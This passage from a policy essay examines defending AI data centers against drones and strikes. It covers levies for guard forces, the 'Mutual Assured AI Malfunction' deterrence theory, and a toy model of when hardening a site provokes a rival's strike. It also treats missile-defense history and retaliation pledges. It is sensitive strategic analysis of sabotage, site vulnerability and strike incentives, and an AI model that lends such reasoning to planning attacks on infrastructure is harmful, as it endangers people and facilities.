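Mandated hardening is the easiest option to start in new projects, since it needs no soldiers and no change in the law on shooting at drones. Russia's decree is a poor model because it sets penalties without defining what counts as adequate protection. A better rule would specify the measures required and the size of blast a shelter must withstand, as VSK's tender did. It would also have to treat existing sites differently, because their frames can't carry a concrete roof.

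In Britain, nuclear operators pay for the armed police force that guards their sites, which is a good precedent for charging data center owners fees. The officers work for a public body, so the companies don't control the weapons. A similar levy of 0.05 percent a year would cost Abilene's owners about $16 million. It would raise roughly $300 million if applied to all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, about enough to defend the 20 largest against slow drones. Owners of small sites would object that they were paying to protect their biggest competitors, so a fair levy would charge large campuses more or spend some of the money on mobile crews that could cover any site.

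Licensed private defense could grow faster. The San Francisco startup Impact Drones plans to keep interceptor drones in sealed containers at data centers and other sites, and hoped to begin trial deliveries in the third quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). An American owner could not legally launch one of these interceptors at a drone. If that changed, someone would have to be held responsible if an interceptor hit a small plane or fell on a house. In Ukraine's system, the military decides whether to fire, and it also sees what else is in the air.

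For the United States today, requiring new sites to be hardened and charging a fee to fund a few mobile public crews look better than providing free missile batteries or relying on private guns. In the Gulf, where the danger is much greater, owners already have enough at stake to pay for full-time crews under the host country's command.

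## Would protecting data centers make a rival more or less likely to strike?

Walls, nets and guns that stop drones and saboteurs probably make an attack less likely, because they take away the cheapest and most deniable ways to strike. Making a site safe from a major power's missiles is riskier, because a rival that expected the site's AI to give its owner dominance might attack before the work was finished.

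### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Fear of dominance is central to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argued against burying data centers. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. A state that controlled it alone might invent weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. The paper argues that either prospect would make rivals fear for their survival and sabotage a superintelligence project before it succeeded. If each side can disable the other's project and both know it, neither dares to try for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

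Most of the sabotage they describe is much milder than a missile strike. It starts with spying and covert interference in training runs, and they think physical attacks on data centers are likely unnecessary. But a rival whose cyberattacks failed would need a stronger threat, so it still matters whether missiles or drones could reach the site.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, the paper gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives the theory about a 25 percent chance of being right. These are one researcher's judgments,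 but they show how a theory can be more likely wrong than right even when each of its steps is fairly plausible.

### How hardening could bring a strike forward

Suppose a rival thinks there is a chance *p* that a project will lead to dominance, which would cost the rival *D*. A strike stops the project with probability *q* and costs the rival *C*, including any retaliation. Striking now is worth

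*p* × *q* × *D* − *C*

The rival can also wait, find out whether the project is dangerous, and strike only if it is. Waiting is worth

*p* × (*q′* × *D* − *C*)

where *q′* is the chance that a later strike would work. If a later strike would not be worth its cost, waiting is worth zero. The table uses made-up values: *p* = 30 percent, *q* = 90 percent, *D* = 100 and *C* = 20.

| Chance that a later strike works | Value of striking now | Value of waiting | Rival's best choice |
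|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (site stays soft) | 7 | 21 | Wait |
| 50% (partly protected) | 7 | 9 | Wait |
| 10% (fully protected) | 7 | 0 | Strike now |

If a data center stays poorly protected, a rival can wait, because it could still strike later. Full protection would remove that option, so the rival would strike before the work is finished. After that, a strike would no longer be worthwhile. The risk is therefore greatest during construction, which could take years for a deeply buried site.

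In this example, the rival has no reason to strike now if it puts the chance of dominance below about 22 percent, even if the site will soon be out of reach. The same holds if its losses from striking rise from 20 to 30, and the losses from attacking a nuclear-armed country would be very high. So hardening provokes a strike only when the rival is already close to ordering one, which is a good reason to start hardening early. Leaving the site unhardened isn't safe either, because the rival would still strike in the 30 percent of cases where the project turned out to be dangerous.

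Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who defend MAIM, make a similar argument without the arithmetic in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that a state that hardened its AI projects and refused to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. They also think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. But they object only to hardening that looks like a drastic escalation, and a net over a chiller would not look like one.

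### The Cold War dispute over missile defense

American and Soviet leaders had a similar argument about defenses against nuclear missiles. In 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that such defenses would drive both countries to build more missiles. Kosygin thought it odd to object to weapons that save lives.

McNamara's side worried most about defending cities. A country with even an imperfect missile defense might strike first, destroy most of the enemy's missiles, and count on its defense to stop the few that survived. The enemy would foresee this and either fire early in a crisis or build more missiles, which cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each to two small defended areas, later reduced to one.

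Supporters of missile defense answered that deterrence could fail, and that missile defense could then save millions of people. It could also stop an accidental launch or a small attack by a third country. Some wanted to defend missile silos instead of cities, because missiles that survive a first strike can still be used to retaliate, so the enemy has less reason to strike. The United States defended silos in North Dakota with the one site the treaty allowed it, but closed the site within months. It left the treaty in 2002.

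In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr says he thinks MAIM gets this history backwards. He points out that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. He compares protecting data centers to protecting missile silos.

MAIM's supporters think protecting data centers is more like shielding cities than missile silos, because it frees the owner to be aggressive. One weakness of the silo comparison is that a missile that survives can only punish an attacker, while an AI project that survives can still give its owner the dominance that the rival feared.

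The better comparison depends on how suddenly AI could shift the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with neither side ever gaining an absolute advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that once AI does AI research without human help, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would let a country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, *D* is much smaller than MAIM assumes. But in the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a mistaken fear could start a war as easily as a justified one.

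### The case for protection

Attacks are most likely to succeed against poorly defended data centers, and not every attacker is a superpower worried about superintelligence. Iran did not carry out its threat against the Stargate campus, as Clancy and Naugle (2026) note in *AI Sovereignty*, but the UAE revised its plans for the site anyway. A country with cheap drones can use such threats to extract concessions, but it would have much less leverage if the site could stop most of the drones.

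An attack by a third party could also start a war if the victim blamed a rival state. If a criminal group burned an American substation during a crisis over Taiwan, many people in Washington would suspect China. Protection lowers the chance that such an attack succeeds. It also gives leaders time to respond by limiting the damage. A president could wait for investigators after losing one data hall and a day of training, but would be under pressure to respond at once after losing the country's main AI project.

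Mazarr would combine hardening, dispersal and active defense with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, so that the United States can avoid disaster whoever leads the race.

Promises would make hardening look less threatening, but they are hard to make credible. Delaney notes that a country with overwhelming power could break any earlier promise. He suggests building AI models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts that the United States would accept that limit.

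### Is there a safe middle level?

A data center could resist drones, intruders and arson but remain vulnerable to a major power's missiles. Shelters over the transformers, fire compartments and a crew with guns and interceptor drones would provide much of this protection at a small fraction of the cost of a large campus. This is the "partly protected" row in the example above. The rival still does best to wait in that case, and would as long as a later strike had at least a 43 percent chance of working.

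Even partial protection could make a missile strike more likely. Sabotage is near the bottom of MAIM's ladder of escalation, and a rival that could no longer use it might turn to missiles. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM might avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a worried government could use a cyberattack instead of a missile.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a narrow target in which security would have to be strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. Physical defenses can come closer to this, because they can stop a criminal gang while leaving a data center vulnerable to a state's cruise missiles. A software weakness left open for Chinese intelligence might also be open to a skilled gang.

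The middle level would also affect the two countries differently. China's conventional missiles can't yet reach the largest American campuses, while American missiles could reach many Chinese sites. If the United States stopped drones and saboteurs, China would have little left to use against those campuses except cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. The same defenses in China wouldn't reduce the threat from American missiles. China might respond by building long-range missiles faster or by hiding its data centers, and hidden sites would make the United States more nervous.

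American debate gives China some reason to worry. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most tasks. It treats strikes as an extreme option, for use if China came close to AGI through a surprise breakthrough. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the report as a proposal for strikes and says many critics called it reckless. Even if strikes are only an extreme option, a cautious Chinese planner would have to prepare for them.

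Russia differs from China because it has no comparable AI project to lose. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it can't compete in any other way. Leaving American sites exposed would therefore let Russia threaten them, while the United States would have no similar Russian project to threaten in return.

### Objections to MAIM, and the replies

**Red lines.** A threat deters best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, but AI improves gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect a country to advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks has proposed a line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this leaves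 almost no time to react. It would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, which outsiders can see.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the grid. This is a fair answer about vagueness, but people would notice a blackout at once, while they might argue for months about whether AI research had become fully automated.

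**Detection.** A government could mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one, or miss a dangerous one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service while American officials think it is racing ahead in AI. Missing a dangerous project is just as plausible, since the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that had needed relatively little computing. If each side fears that the other is about to strike, both may try to strike first.

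Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that inspections under MAIM would reduce it. MIRI calls the plan circular because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but could get them only if the threat were already believable.

Some kinds of protection make detection harder. An underground hall or a secret location hides information about a data center's chips, but a concrete shelter over a transformer doesn't. In the earlier example, the rival benefits from waiting only because it can learn more, so concealment removes a reason to wait even if the site is no harder to destroy.

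**Attribution.** Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a victim would always know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require this knowledge, because the risk of losing a project discourages a race no matter who causes the loss. That is true of deterrence, but the attacks are also meant to warn the victim that it has gone too far, and it would learn very little about that from an anonymous fire.

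MAIM attacks could lead to a wider war, and fear of that war might deter them. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could harden its sites, keep its progress secret and promise massive retaliation, though they admit that this would also be risky. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But an attacker might need to hit fewer targets, since three campuses hold about a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks.

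Even successful sabotage might only slow a project down. MIRI notes that developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, and that the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. The attacker might then threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would be far more dangerous.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) adds that a state has little reason to give up its AI project to avoid an attack, since it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still push a rival toward less dangerous methods and make it spend money on hardening instead of research. By that reasoning, some hardening is a sign that MAIM is working.

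### A pledge to retaliate for attacks on companies

Deterrence can also rely on punishment. After Iran's strikes in the Gulf, Emily Harding of CSIS proposed that the United States treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country itself. Under her proposal, the government would not name the companies, so that an enemy couldn't tell which ones were safe to hit, and it would answer the first test of the policy with "decisive force".

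The pledge would add little at home, because a missile strike on Abilene would be an attack on the United States under any policy. It would matter mostly abroad, where neither American air defenses nor the host country's can reliably protect the sites. It would require almost nothing of the United States unless someone tested it, and it might deter a government that hoped to frighten American companies without starting a war.

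But the pledge probably would not have stopped the attacks that inspired it. The United States was already bombing Iran when the drones hit Amazon, so Iran had little more to fear from American retaliation. Sabotage is also difficult to punish. Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it is hard to make credible threats against limited or deniable attacks.

The two halves of Harding's proposal also conflict. Leaving the companies unnamed lets a president decide case by case, but promising decisive force removes much of that freedom. If the first attack were a single drone that damaged an empty hall in Bahrain, the president would have to start a war over it or publicly break the pledge.

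International law is a further obstacle. In 2003, in a case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice found that an attack on an American-owned tanker flying another country's flag was not in itself an attack on the United States. The same reasoning might apply to an attack on an Amazon-owned data center in another country.

A narrower pledge would be easier to believe. The US government could promise to respond in proportion to the damage, but only to attacks that kill people or stop services the public depends on. It could also limit the pledge to companies that had built agreed protections and backups, to avoid rewarding careless owners.

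### Russia and Ukraine's retaliation in kind

The prospect of retaliation in kind did not stop Russia from striking Ukrainian data centers first. It attacked those of at least eight companies before Ukraine hit Yandex in October. By then Ukraine had struck Russian refineries more than a hundred times in 2026 alone, so Moscow knew that Ukrainian drones could reach large industrial sites.

Russia also had a lot to lose, because so many of its services ran on Yandex. Ukraine was better prepared, according to CSIS, because it had moved important data to cloud sites inside and outside the country. Under MAIM, the side with more to lose should have been more careful. Russia's leaders may have misjudged how exposed Yandex was, or may not have cared.

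It is harder to tell whether Ukraine's response restrained Russia afterward. A fall in Russian strikes on data centers after October 8 would be some evidence that it did, but Russia might have struck less because it ran out of good targets or needed its drones to attack the power grid. Ukraine also had its own reasons to keep striking, since its strikes disrupted life across Russia.

Strikes during a war are weak evidence about peacetime, because a country already at war has little more to lose by striking. Russia and Ukraine had been bombing each other for years, so attacking one more kind of target added little risk for either. In the earlier example, if the attacker's loss from striking falls from 20 to 2, it becomes worthwhile to attack a soft site at once if the site will soon be out of reach, even when the chance of dominance is only 3 percent. China would risk the full loss if it attacked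 an American data center in peacetime, because the attack could start a war.
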